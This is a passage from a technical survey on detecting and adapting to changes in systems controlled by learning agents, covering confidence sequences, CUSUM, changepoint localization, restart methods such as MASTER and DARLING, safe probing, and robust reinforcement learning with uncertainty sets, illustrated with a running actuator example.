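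The average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α steps, where α is the maximum chance that any given sequence ever excludes the true value. Suppose α = 0.0001 and a counter rises by 10,000 each time a sequence first excludes the true value. Each sequence then adds at most 1 to the counter on average. The agent starts one sequence per step, so the counter takes at least 10,000 steps on average to reach 10,000. If nothing has changed, the sequences overlap until at least one of them has excluded the true value, so a false alarm cannot come before the counter reaches 10,000. The argument does not require independent readings, which matters for a controller because each state depends on the one before.

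The agent can also keep the chance of ever having a false alarm to at most α by using a smaller error level for each new sequence. Shekhar and Ramdas suggest 6α/(π²n²) for the sequence that starts at step n, which adds up to α over all n. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

The table compares these methods for the jump from 1 to 1.05 with α = 0.0001. It uses Howard and colleagues' formula and ignores the noise in the averages.

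| Detector | False alarms | Delay after 1,000 old readings | Delay after 100,000 old readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, given both gains | 10,000 steps or more on average | 74 | 74 |
| One confidence sequence | 0.01% chance of ever having one | 1,340 | 7,500 |
| New sequence at every step | 10,000 steps or more on average | 275 | 125 |
| New sequence at every step, shrinking α | 0.01% chance of ever having one | 570 | 340 |

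More old data help the repeated sequences because they give a more precise estimate of the old gain. Shekhar and Ramdas's proven limit on the delay is much longer than the delay in the table. For 1,000 old readings, their general theorem guarantees only that the average delay is at most about 15,000 steps, partly because it allows for the true gain lying at the edge of each interval.

Their earlier detector uses one forward sequence from the first reading and, at each step, a new backward sequence from the latest reading. It raises an alarm when the two don't overlap. At each step, either sequence might exclude the true value, so the guaranteed average time to a false alarm is only about half as long, at 1/(2α) − 3/2. Building a sequence backward also typically requires independent readings, which rules out most control problems.

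Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, detect changes sooner by adding up evidence. For each candidate value, their detector measures how badly the readings since each possible starting step fit that value, and sums the results. It raises an alarm once the total is high for every candidate. In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation after 500 readings, it detected the change in 17.3 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the repeated sequences. For a shift of two standard deviations, the delays were 5.2 and 6.3 steps. A version for two-state Markov chains detects changes in transition probabilities.

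Saha and Ramdas also prove that some changes come too early to detect. If the actuator's gain jumps from 1 to 1.05 after ten readings, a detector that isn't given either gain, and has at most a 0.01% chance of ever raising a false alarm, has at most a 21% chance of ever detecting the change. This is because the later data look just like data from an actuator whose gain was always 1.05. Such a change does little harm to an agent that averages its readings, because the ten old readings soon carry almost no weight in the average.

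### What an alarm can mean

An alarm, like an empty parameter set, does not show which assumption has failed. The dynamics may have changed, the model may have been wrong from the start, or the noise may be heavier than assumed.

With the curved actuator, a new input can set off an alarm even though the actuator has not changed. After 1,000 readings at u = 1, the agent has an interval of about 1.3 ± 0.017 for the gain. Then it sends u = 2, and the response implies a gain of about 1.6. With α = 0.0001, a new confidence sequence has a half-width of 0.24 after that single reading, so the detector usually raises an alarm immediately.

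The same ambiguity arises if the agent monitors its prediction errors instead of its parameters. In their paper on backward sequences, Shekhar and Ramdas apply the detector to the losses of a fixed classifier, so it reacts only to changes that increase the classifier's average loss. But that average can rise either because the correct labels have changed or because more inputs now come from a region where the classifier was never accurate.

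More noise than the agent assumed can also cause alarms. Suppose CUSUM is set to detect a rise from 1 to 1.05 with a threshold of 9.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.1, the average time to a false alarm falls from about 140,000 steps to about 310. Estimating the noise from the data doesn't always help. Howard and colleagues simulated readings that were 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Intervals that plugged in the estimated variance were too narrow and excluded the true mean too often. A long run of zeros makes the estimated variance too small, so the next 1 looks like a change.

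*Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) reduces this problem with confidence sequences that limit the influence of extreme readings and need only an upper bound on the variance. In the paper's experiments, these sequences were about as narrow as ones that assume light tails. *Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Non-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2025) uses the repeated-sequence detector for bandits with heavy-tailed rewards. The agent still has to know the bound, and false alarms can become more frequent again if the noise exceeds it.

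### When did the change happen?

An alarm comes some time after the change, and the agent may want to know when the change happened, for example to decide which data to discard. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) constructs a confidence set for the time of the change from the data up to the alarm. The method works with any detector, including one whose inner workings are unknown.

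The method tests each step t before the alarm as a possible time of change. In the simplest version, the distributions before and after the change are known, and the method rejects t if some run of readings ending just before t fits the new distribution much better than the old one, or if some run starting at t fits the old one much better. The steps it doesn't reject form the set. For the jump from 1 to 1.05, each reading placed on the wrong side of the change adds only 0.125 to the log-likelihood ratio on average. If rejecting a step requires a likelihood ratio of 40, for instance, the set will typically extend about 30 readings to either side of the true change, though it can't extend past the alarm.

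When the alarm comes after a real change, the method guarantees that the set contains the time of the change with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Saha and Ramdas prove that no such guarantee can also cover false alarms if the detector is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. When an alarm is false, any change is still in the future, so no set of past steps can contain it. The agent still gets a plausible-looking range of times, even though nothing has changed. The method also needs the distribution before the change, or an extra assumption if the agent knows only a class of possible distributions.

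The agent can still use the set to help find the cause of an alarm by comparing the set with its record of past commands. If the set includes the step at which the agent first sent u = 2, the model may be wrong at that command, and the agent can check by returning to u = 1. If the agent sent the same command throughout the set and for some time before it, a new input cannot explain the alarm. The remaining explanations are a real change or a wrong assumption about the noise.

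## Restarting after a detected change

Once a detector raises an alarm, the agent can discard its old data and return to its initial wide uncertainty set. It then learns again as if the system were constant, tests new readings for a change, and restarts at the next alarm.

Suppose the actuator's gain jumps from 1 to 1.05 after 10,000 readings, when the agent's interval is 1 ± 0.002. A CUSUM detector set for this shift raises an alarm after about 74 steps. The agent restarts, and 100 readings later its interval is about 1.05 ± 0.02. Without the restart, it would have taken about 6.5 million readings for the interval to include the new gain.

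A restart restores coverage only if the initial set contains the new true value. Suppose the agent's initial set contains gains from 0.5 to 1.5, and a technician installs a motor with a gain of 2. After the restart, the agent sends a command of 0.8, which is safe for every gain in the set. The new motor produces a response of 1.6, which breaks the valve.

### Resetting when a measurement does not fit

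The simplest test looks at one measurement at a time. Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *Event-triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, use such a test to tune settings whose performance changes over time. Their algorithm, ET-GP-UCB, models performance with a Gaussian process, as SafeOpt does, and tries the setting with the highest upper bound, as if nothing ever changed. Let μ(x) and σ(x) be the model's mean and standard deviation at setting x, s the standard deviation of the noise, and n the number of steps since the last reset. A measurement y triggers a reset when

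$$|y - \mu(x)| > c_n\,\bigl(\sigma(x) + s\bigr), \qquad c_n = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{3\delta}}$$

The algorithm then keeps only the measurement that set off the trigger. If performance is constant and the model is right, the probability that the trigger ever fires is at most δ. Brunzema and colleagues set δ to 0.1 in all their experiments.

For the actuator after 1,000 readings, c is about 5.9 and the threshold about 0.61. A jump in the gain from 1 to 2 almost always triggers a reset on the first new reading. For a jump to 1.05, a reset on that reading would require a noise value of more than five standard deviations. The trigger doesn't add up evidence from several readings, so it misses small changes that CUSUM detects. It is also slow to detect drift. If the gain rises by 0.0001 per step from the start, the trigger typically fires after about 7,000 steps, when the true gain is 1.7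 and the estimate is 1.35.

Brunzema and colleagues compared their algorithm, ET-GP-UCB, with one that resets at fixed intervals and one that gradually forgets old data. On artificial functions that changed at a constant rate, gradual forgetting did best when it used the correct rate. With a wrong rate, it did worse than ET-GP-UCB, which doesn't need to know the rate. Resets at fixed intervals did worse than ET-GP-UCB's triggered resets in every test.

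Two further tests used less regular changes. In one, every ten minutes the agent could read one of 46 temperature sensors in an office, and it tried to pick the warmest. In the other, it tuned a controller that balances a pole on a simulated cart, and the friction rose by a factor of 2.5 at step 100. ET-GP-UCB had the lowest regret in both tests.

The trigger checks only the setting the agent has just tried. If another setting becomes better, the agent finds out only if it happens to try that setting.

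### MASTER: many copies of one learner

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, address this problem with MASTER, a procedure that can wrap around many existing learning algorithms. The learner must supply an optimistic prediction g of the reward it could get. If f* is the expected reward of the best policy and R the reward the agent receives, the loss in each round is

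$$f^* - R = (f^* - g) + (g - R)$$

The agent can observe the second part. If its predictions stay well above its rewards, its current policy has probably become worse. The agent cannot observe the first part because it doesn't know f*. That part grows when a policy the agent has neglected becomes better than the rest, and an agent that has been running for a long time rarely tries such policies.

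MASTER therefore starts new copies of the learner at random times. It divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. One copy runs through the whole block, and shorter copies may start within it. Suppose a block has 1,024 rounds and the learner's average regret falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. MASTER divides the block into 16 slots of 64 rounds and starts a copy in each with probability 1/4. It also starts a one-round copy in each round with probability 1/32, and treats the lengths in between similarly.

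At any time, only the shortest running copy acts and learns. The others pause and later resume where they stopped. Short copies can quickly reveal large changes, while longer copies are precise enough to reveal small changes.

Two tests determine when to restart everything. Let U be the lowest optimistic prediction since the block began. If the system doesn't change, U is very likely at least as high as the best policy's reward.

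1. When a copy that lasted m rounds ends, MASTER restarts if the average reward over those rounds was at least U + 9r(m).
2. After every round, MASTER restarts if the predictions since the start of the block have exceeded the rewards by at least 3r(k) on average, where k is the number of rounds in the block so far.

The margin r is

$$r(m) = 6\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\log(T/\delta)\,\rho(m)$$

where T is the total number of rounds, δ the allowed probability of failure and ρ(m) the learner's guaranteed average regret over m rounds in a constant system.

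According to Wei and Luo, MASTER's dynamic regret is of the order of the smaller of

$$\sqrt{LT} \qquad \text{and} \qquad V^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}$$

leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem. L is the number of periods without change, and V is the total variation. MASTER needs to know neither. With ten such periods in a million rounds, √(LT) is about 3,200.

For a Markov decision process that never resets, Wei and Luo also adapt the margin that Cheung and colleagues add to transition probabilities. Their version starts with a small margin, doubles it when necessary, and restarts if the total widening becomes too large. It still requires either the largest diameter or the amount of change in the system as an input to reach the bound above.

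### Can MASTER's tests ever fire?

MASTER's margins are so large that its tests may never raise an alarm. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, point out that rewards between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1. The first test can therefore fire only if 9r(m) is at most 1. Since ρ(m) is at least 1/√m and no copy lasts longer than T rounds, this requires

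$$54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\log(T/\delta) \le \sqrt{T}$$

Even if δ is close to 1, T must be at least 1.24 billion. For a bandit with two arms, the learner's regret bound raises the minimum to 143 billion, or four and a half years at 1,000 decisions per second.

Gerogiannis and colleagues give a limit of 1.24 billion rounds for both tests. But the second test's margin is only a third as large, so by the same calculation it could fire from about 80 million rounds, which is still far longer than most experiments. In shorter runs, MASTER starts and stops copies at random without reacting to changes. Gerogiannis and colleagues also calculate that MASTER's regret bound, with its constants and logarithms included, exceeds T until T is about 4 × 10¹⁴. Below that, the bound is uninformative because regret can never exceed T.

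In *DARLING*, a later paper on episodic problems, the same researchers (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) calculate that MASTER's tests need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes in Markov decision processes with finitely many states, and at least 7.7 × 10²⁰ in the paper's simplest experimental settings.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also report an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. One step of the proof estimates how long MASTER takes to start a copy of a given length. It assumes that a copy starts at each opportunity with its scheduled probability, given that the block is still running. They object that when the block ends depends on which copies start, so conditioning on the block still running changes that probability. In the main text they write that, to their knowledge, nobody can fix the error, but in the appendix they write only that they doubt there is an easy fix.

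The objection seems weaker than either statement. Whether the block is still running at step t depends only on copies that started before t. MASTER randomizes each copy's start independently, so the fact that the block is still running doesn't by itself change the probability that a new copy starts at t. The proof also uses a condition on the active copy's prediction at t, which a new copy could change, so that part of the proof may still need a repair. Wei and Luo do not appear to have published a reply.

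Other work still relies on MASTER. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, can closely approximate MASTER, so the transformer's regret guarantee is only as good as MASTER's.

### Why an agent has to probe

A confident agent rarely collects the data that would show it is wrong. Suppose an optimistic agent knows that one option has a mean reward of 0.8 and estimates the other's at 0.5. It tries the second option only when the upper end of that option's interval exceeds 0.8. If the interval's half-width in round t is √(2 ln t / n) after n tries, the agent has tried the second option about 256 times by round 100,000. It then waits about 4,600 rounds before trying it again. If the second option's mean rises to 0.9 during the wait, the agent gets no evidence of the change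 until it tries that option again.

The agent can avoid such waits by deliberately trying neglected actions, which is called probing. *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) describes a method by Suk and Kpotufe (2022) that detects changes of size Δ by retesting all K arms for about K/Δ² rounds. With ten arms, that is about 1,000 rounds for a change of 0.1 and 4,000 for a change of 0.05.

Gerogiannis and colleagues propose an algorithm called DARLING in place of MASTER. DARLING runs an ordinary learner in most episodes, but at regular intervals it inserts a probing episode in which it chooses every action at random. It uses the data from the probing episodes only to detect changes, so the learner's own guarantee still applies between restarts.

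For each combination of state, action and step in the episode, DARLING stores the rewards collected while probing. For each possible next state, it also stores a 1 if that state followed and a 0 otherwise. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, this gives 800 sequences of rewards and 8,000 of transitions. A generalized likelihood ratio test checks each sequence for a shift in its average. If any test raises an alarm, DARLING resets the learner and all the stored sequences at the end of the episode.

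Monitoring transitions directly lets DARLING detect a change before the learner's total reward clearly drops. It also gives some indication of what changed, because each test checks a particular state and action.

### What DARLING guarantees

With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, T episodes and N changes, DARLING has dynamic regret of order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$$

up to logarithms. The square root arises because the agent relearns after every change. If the changes are evenly spaced, each period lasts about T/N episodes and costs regret proportional to √(T/N), so N periods cost √(NT). Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a smaller bound in general. In their proof, most action sequences have an equal chance of leading to a good or a bad state. In each period, the system may give a slightly better chance to the sequence the agent is likely to try least. The agent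 has too little data on that sequence to notice.

The upper bound holds if changes are far enough apart for DARLING to collect enough probing data before and after each one, and if random actions reach every state at every step with at least some minimum probability. In a corridor where only one of four actions leads forward at each of ten doors, random actions reach the end about once in a million episodes. DARLING would therefore almost never detect a change at the end, even if the learner walked there in every ordinary episode.

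Gerogiannis and colleagues also extend DARLING to linear MDPs, where the state space can be infinite. In this setting, DARLING probes only a few frequently visited state-action pairs whose features together cover every direction. With d features, its regret is of order d√(H³NT), which again matches a lower bound.

DARLING was tested on ten benchmarks of 50,000 episodes each, with up to 659 changes on average. It earned more reward than every competing method, including MASTER, in all the tests with sudden changes, and it also did well when the system drifted. It took 0.83 milliseconds per episode in problems with finitely many states and 1.67 milliseconds in linear MDPs.

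It isn't clear how much of this success came from detecting changes. The conditions of the theorem did not hold in most of the experiments. Gerogiannis and colleagues also set the probing rate by the formula in their theorem, which after k − 1 restarts is one episode in every 1/α, with

$$\alpha = \frac{\sqrt{kSAH}}{2\sqrt{T}\,(\log T)^2}$$

For the example with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that means one probing episode in about 1,850 before the first restart, or 27 probing episodes in the whole run. Each combination of state, action and step would appear in fewer than one of them on average. At the paper's alarm threshold, even a reward that switches from always 0 to always 1 takes 14 readings to detect, and collecting 14 readings for a typical combination would take about a million episodes. In a system of this size, DARLING would miss nearly all of 659 changes, so any advantage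 would have to come mostly from its base learner.

The regret bound doesn't explain the results either. With 659 changes in a system of this size, √(SAH³NT) is about 3.2 million, while the maximum total reward is one million. DARLING needs far less data than MASTER to react to a change, but its guarantee is also useful only in much longer runs or with far fewer changes.

### Changes that the current policy cannot reveal

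Some changes leave no trace in ordinary data. An idle actuator's readings, for example, look the same after a technician replaces the motor. No detector can find such a change until the agent sends a different command.

Nguyen and Huynh call such changes dormant in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026). A robot might lose most of the power in a joint that its current task doesn't use, and then receive a new task that needs that joint. In their setting, the agent can prepare by running a small number of probes before it learns what the new task is. It has to find the faulty part, estimate how much power remains, and decide for each possible task whether to use a corrected policy or a safe fallback.

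Their method, EG-MPT, chooses probes from a fixed list, each exercising one part. It compares the robot's response with its models' predictions for a healthy part and a faulty one, and updates the probability that each part is faulty. It then picks the probe that should give the largest reduction in expected loss per unit of cost. The table shows the percentage of faults each method detected in six simulated systems. All methods chose from the same list of probes.

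| System | Random probes | Best competing method | EG-MPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.5% | 32.5% | 55.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 8.5% | 33.5% | 75.0% |
| Hopper | 88.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Humanoid | 3.5% | 24.0% | 16.5% |
| Swimmer | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Walker2d | 30.5% | 77.0% | 73.5% |

Well-chosen probes clearly helped in the systems where random ones found few faults. Detection also depended on the number of probes allowed. In a separate test, EG-MPT detected 20% of faults when it could make two probes before the new task arrived, and 48% when it could make four.

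EG-MPT assumes that at most one part fails and that its models predict the effects of each fault well. It uses the fallback unless a calculated lower bound on the corrected policy's reward is high enough. In tests with faults of a severity not included in its calibration data, it used the fallback 64% of the time, and its lower bounds still had a violation rate of 27%. Nguyen and Huynh state that the guarantee depends on the model, so an unexpected kind of fault could cause errors in both the diagnosis and the decision to proceed.

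### Probing a dangerous system

DARLING's random probes could destroy the actuator. If the gain is 1 and the agent draws commands uniformly at random between 0 and 1.5, each command has a 20% chance of producing a response above 1.2 and breaking the valve. In a probing episode of 20 commands, the chance of at least one such response is about 99%.

Smaller probes are safer. If the gain jumps from 1 to 2, the first probe at u = 0.8 would break the valve, but at u = 0.1 the response rises only from 0.1 to 0.2, far below the limit. That shift is one standard deviation of the noise, so a CUSUM detector with a threshold of 9.2 would detect it after about 18 readings.

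But small probes may not reveal what happens at larger commands. At u = 0.1, the curved actuator, whose response is u + 0.3u², gives 0.103, while a linear actuator with a gain of 1 gives 0.1. The agent would need thousands of readings to tell the two apart. At u = 1, the difference is three standard deviations of the noise, but the response of 1.3 breaks the valve. In such a system, the agent might have to probe in a simulator or on a test bench, or avoid commands it cannot check safely.

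### Restarting or forgetting

A restart is better suited to rare, sudden changes. Suppose an agent in a bandit problem always uses its last w readings. Its estimates stay imprecise, which costs about 1/√w per round, and after each change it takes about w rounds to replace the old data. With L changes in T rounds, the regret is roughly

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{w}} + Lw$$

The best window has about (T/L)^(2/3) readings and gives regret of order L^(1/3)T^(2/3). According to Wei and Luo, fixed forgetting factors and restarts at fixed intervals can't improve on this rate either. An agent that restarts only after changes has regret of order √(LT), because its estimates keep getting more precise between changes. For ten changes in a million rounds, the first rate is about 21,500 and the second about 3,200. Gerogiannis and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Peng and Papadimitriou that, in the worst case,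 it often takes no more computation to restart than to adapt continuously, and sometimes less.

These rates assume that the agent detects changes promptly and rarely restarts by mistake. After 10,000 readings of a constant gain, the actuator's interval is ±0.002. A false alarm widens it to the initial 0.5–1.5, and the agent needs another 10,000 readings to get back to ±0.002. With forgetting at λ = 0.99, the interval never gets narrower than ±0.014, which the restarted agent reaches after about 200 readings. So the restarting agent has the narrower interval most of the time, unless alarms come every few hundred steps.

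A false alarm does more harm when the agent has more to relearn. DARLING discards everything it has learned about all 800 combinations in the example, even if a real change affected only one. If exploration is dangerous, the agent also has to repeat the risky part of learning. An overly cautious initial set reduces this risk, but the agent then performs poorly until it has collected enough data.

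Forgetting suits steady drift better than restarting does. With λ = 0.99, the actuator's estimate lags a drift of 0.0001 per step by 0.01, whereas the lag reached about 0.35 before the first reset with ET-GP-UCB's trigger. A more sensitive detector would restart sooner, but the data collected after the restart would immediately start going out of date. Neither method helps with a dormant change, although ordinary forgetting widens the interval while the actuator is idle.

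An agent could also discard only part of its data. Brunzema and colleagues suggest studying such partial resets because a full reset can remove information that is still valid. For example, if DARLING's alarm came from one state and action, the agent could relearn that pair and keep its other data. It would then need further probes to check that nothing else had changed.

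## Sets that never shrink below a floor

A restart helps only after the agent has noticed a change. An agent can guard against errors it never notices by keeping some of its uncertainty however much data it collects. Suppose the agent controlling the actuator permanently adds 0.1 to the half-width of its 95% interval. After 10,000 readings at a gain of 1, it still treats gains from about 0.9 to 1.1 as possible, so the largest command it considers safe is about 1.09. If the gain then rises to 1.1, the response to that command stays just under the limit of 1.2. With the ordinary interval, the agent would have sent 1.198 and broken the valve.

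The added 0.1 puts a floor under the width of the set, much like the ε term in a bandit's radius, but the agent still gives old readings as much weight as new ones. If the gain jumps from 1 to 2 after 1,000 readings and the agent keeps averaging, the widened interval still needs about 8,800 more readings to reach 2, compared with 26 million without the floor. Under the steady drift of 0.0001 per step, the true gain leaves the interval after about 2,100 steps instead of 250.

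### A fixed radius around a learned centre

In robust reinforcement learning, the set is usually a ball around a nominal model, which describes the environment the agent trains in. For each state s and action a, the ball contains every distribution P over next states that is close enough to the nominal one:

$$\mathcal{U}^\sigma(s,a) = \{P : D(P, P^\star(\cdot \mid s,a)) \le \sigma\}$$

D is a measure of distance and σ is the radius of the uncertainty set. The designer chooses both the set's shape and its size (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

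Suppose an action has a success rate of 0.9 in training, D is the total variation distance (half the ℓ1 distance), and σ is 0.1. The worst model in the ball moves 0.1 of the probability from success to failure, so the planner assumes a success rate of 0.8. The agent's estimate of the training rate is accurate to within about 0.06 after 100 tries and 0.006 after 10,000. As this error shrinks, the guaranteed success rate approaches 0.8. The guarantee holds after training if the success rate in the new conditions is at least 0.8.

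Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *ORVIT*, study an agent that has to learn the nominal model by acting in the training environment. In each episode, the agent

1. estimates the transition probabilities from its counts,
2. computes the worst expected value over a ball of radius σ around the estimate,
3. adds a bonus for statistical error, which shrinks as data accumulate, and
4. takes the actions with the highest resulting values and records what happens.

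The agent is thus optimistic about what it hasn't yet learned of the training environment, and pessimistic about how later conditions may differ from it. Its regret is the gap between the best achievable worst-case value and the worst-case value of its own policy, summed over K episodes. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and the χ² distance, which averages squared relative changes in probability, the bound is of order

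$$\sqrt{H^4(1+\sigma)SAK}$$

up to logarithms. The average gap per episode shrinks as 1/√K while σ stays fixed. A wider ball slows learning only moderately, since raising σ from 0.5 to 5 doubles the bound. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the bound contains an extra factor of e^(H²), which is about 10⁴³ for episodes of ten steps, so it is of no practical use.

In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) simulate a betting game and a walk across a slippery frozen lake. The algorithm had lower robust regret in these simulations than a non-robust method and an earlier robust one. Ghosh and colleagues scored every policy by its worst case over the assumed set, so the comparison doesn't show how the policies would perform if conditions changed by more than σ.

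### Changes that no radius covers

The χ² and Kullback–Leibler distances are infinite if a distribution gives any probability to a next state that the nominal model rules out, so a ball of any radius excludes every such model. In an earlier example, a machine earns 1 per step and never breaks down in the model, but in reality it breaks down with probability 0.005 per step. With either distance, the worst-case value stays at 100 for every radius σ, while the real value is 66.9. A total variation ball of radius 0.005 contains the real machine, and its worst-case value is 66.9.

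Total variation makes learning harder because the worst case may lead to states that the agent never visits in training and so can't learn about. In *Scaling Online Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the same researchers deal with this by assuming failure states, such as a broken machine, which earn nothing and which the agent cannot leave. The agent knows without visiting such a state that it is worth zero, the lowest possible value. With this assumption and some conditions on how the agent approximates values, they prove regret of order √K even for very large state spaces.

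The same radius also means different things under different distances. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) used a radius of 0.5 for three kinds of ball in a planner that searches a tree of possible futures. The table shows how often each version crossed the frozen lake when it planned for a 30% chance of slipping.

| Planner | Actual slip chance 10% | 30%, as planned | 50% |
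|---|---|---|---|
| No ball | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Total variation | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| χ² | 55% | 35% | 18% |
| Wasserstein | 58% | 32% | 20% |

The robust versions did better even when the model was exactly right. Dam and colleagues suggest that caution may help by itself. But no policy can beat the best policy for a correct model, so the non-robust planner had probably not found that policy. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of robustness from the quality of the search, and it can't rule out that a floor hurts performance.

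### A set whose centre follows the data

Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fixed sets are hard to construct, tend to be too large, and cannot adapt to changing dynamics. Their agent keeps a posterior over the transition probabilities of each state and action, and plans for the worst distribution within an ℓ1 distance ψ of the posterior mean. New data move the centre of this set, but the radius ψ stays fixed because re-optimising it as the data change would be computationally hard.

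The agent also tracks how uncertain it is about each action's worst-case value. The Uncertainty Robust Bellman Equation, or URBE, gives an upper bound w on the variance of that value at step h:

$$w_h(s,a) = \nu_h(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\mathbb{E}[\hat p(s' \mid s,a)]\,w_{h+1}(s',a')$$

Here π is the policy and p̂ is the worst-case transition probabilities. In practice, the local uncertainty ν is β²/n, where β is a constant and n is the number of visits. The equation adds uncertainty about later states to the uncertainty about earlier choices. Suppose β and γ are 1 and the agent has tried an action 100 times. That action is always followed by a final action, which the agent has tried only 4 times. Then w for the first action is 1/100 + 1/4 = 0.26, compared with 0.02 if the agent had tried both 100 times. The agent adds a random multiple of √w to each action's worst-case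 value and takes the action with the highest total, so it sometimes tests actions with low worst-case values.

A variance bonus of β²/n falls with every visit whether or not the dynamics have changed, although Derman and colleagues describe the bonus as a way to detect changes in how adverse the environment is. The posterior mean also still averages old and new data. If an action succeeds 80% of the time for 1,000 tries and then only 10% of the time, a set with ψ = 0.4 will not contain the new rate until about 2,500 tries after the change.

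A test of the idea under changing dynamics used a small system with one safe action, which paid 0.14, and three risky ones, which paid 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The value of p was 0.001, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 in turn, and the learning agents' rewards were averaged over ten runs. A robust planner whose fixed set covered every p always took the safe action. The URBE agent was less conservative than this planner, and it earned more than a similar Bayesian agent that ignored the worst case. But the schedule favoured risk. If the four periods were equally long, always taking a risky action would have averaged 0.45.

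DQN-URBE, built for larger problems, uses a neural network to estimate the values. In one test, a simulated rover had to cross a 10 × 10 grid, with a 0.5% chance of failure on each move towards the goal. The uncertainty set contained 15 failure probabilities sampled between 0 and 1. A standard robust agent never reached the goal, even under the training conditions. If the sampling was uniform, the largest of the 15 probabilities would be 0.94 on average, so staying away from the goal was a sensible response to a set that was far too wide. DQN-URBE reached the goal under the training conditions, and sometimes reached it when the failure chance was 20%.

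In the last test, both agents learned to balance a pole on a cart. After they had converged, the pole's length changed from 0.75 to 1.25. DQN-URBE had learned more slowly at first, but it recovered to the maximum reward, while the standard robust agent never regained its earlier level. DQN-URBE keeps its uncertainty set fixed to save computation, so its recovery is evidence for continued exploration rather than for an adaptive set.

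### Hypotheses that are themselves sets

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) builds permanent uncertainty into every hypothesis. Each hypothesis assigns every action a convex set of outcome distributions instead of the usual single distribution. A convex set includes all mixtures of its members. Each time the agent acts, nature, meaning whatever determines the outcomes, may choose any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on what the agent has done before.

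This makes it much easier for the class to contain the truth, because it needs to contain only a true constraint on the system, not a complete description. No gain θ fits the curved actuator, whose average response is u + 0.3u². But for commands between 0 and 1, the average response lies between u and 1.3u, and this remains true if the response changes within that range. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities can describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but the people around it may react to its past behaviour in ways that only a set can describe.

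For a hypothesis M, let $f^M(a)$ be the lowest expected reward of action a over the set M(a). Regret over T rounds compares the agent with the best such guarantee:

$$T\max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\right]$$

where M is a true hypothesis and nature behaves as badly as M allows. Suppose that under M, option 1 pays between 0.3 and 0.9 on average and option 2 pays 0.5. The benchmark is then 0.5 per round, even if option 1 actually pays 0.8 every time. If the class also contains the sharper hypothesis that option 1 always pays 0.8, and this is true, low regret requires an average near 0.8. Now suppose option 1 pays 0.8 for the first tenth of the run and 0.35 afterwards. The sharper hypothesis is false, and an agent that stayed with option 1 would average 0.395. But M is still true, so an agent with low regret still averages about 0.5 or more.

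This benchmark is weaker than the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it partly because regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length in some robust Markov decision processes.

Their main theorem bounds regret by

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H}) + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}$$

The agent relies on an estimator that predicts outcomes. Here β bounds the estimator's total error, α bounds how much it overestimates rewards in total, and δ is the allowed probability that either bound fails. The coefficient dec measures how much reward per round the agent may lose against hypotheses in the class 𝓗 that are hard to distinguish from its current predictions. (This ε measures statistical error, not misspecification.)

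α is needed here because, unlike with ordinary hypotheses, predictions can be accurate and still very optimistic. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an option pays at least 0.7, the option always pays 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so β doesn't count it as an error, but it is 0.1 too high in every round. Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a betting market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. An extra bettor profits whenever the predictions overestimate rewards, which forces the market to correct them.

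For 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is about 14.5 and α is about 5,400. If dec equals ε, the whole bound is about 15,000, or 0.015 per round. The agent discards hypotheses whose accumulated error exceeds β, so its list shrinks, but each remaining hypothesis keeps its full width. The theorem still requires at least one true hypothesis in the class.

Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order √T for robust linear bandits and for robust Markov decision processes with finitely many states, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a class of linear problems. In these problems, a hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome. For example, the flows from two valves might have to add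 up to the commanded total, with nature choosing the split. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so they are unlikely to have efficient algorithms.

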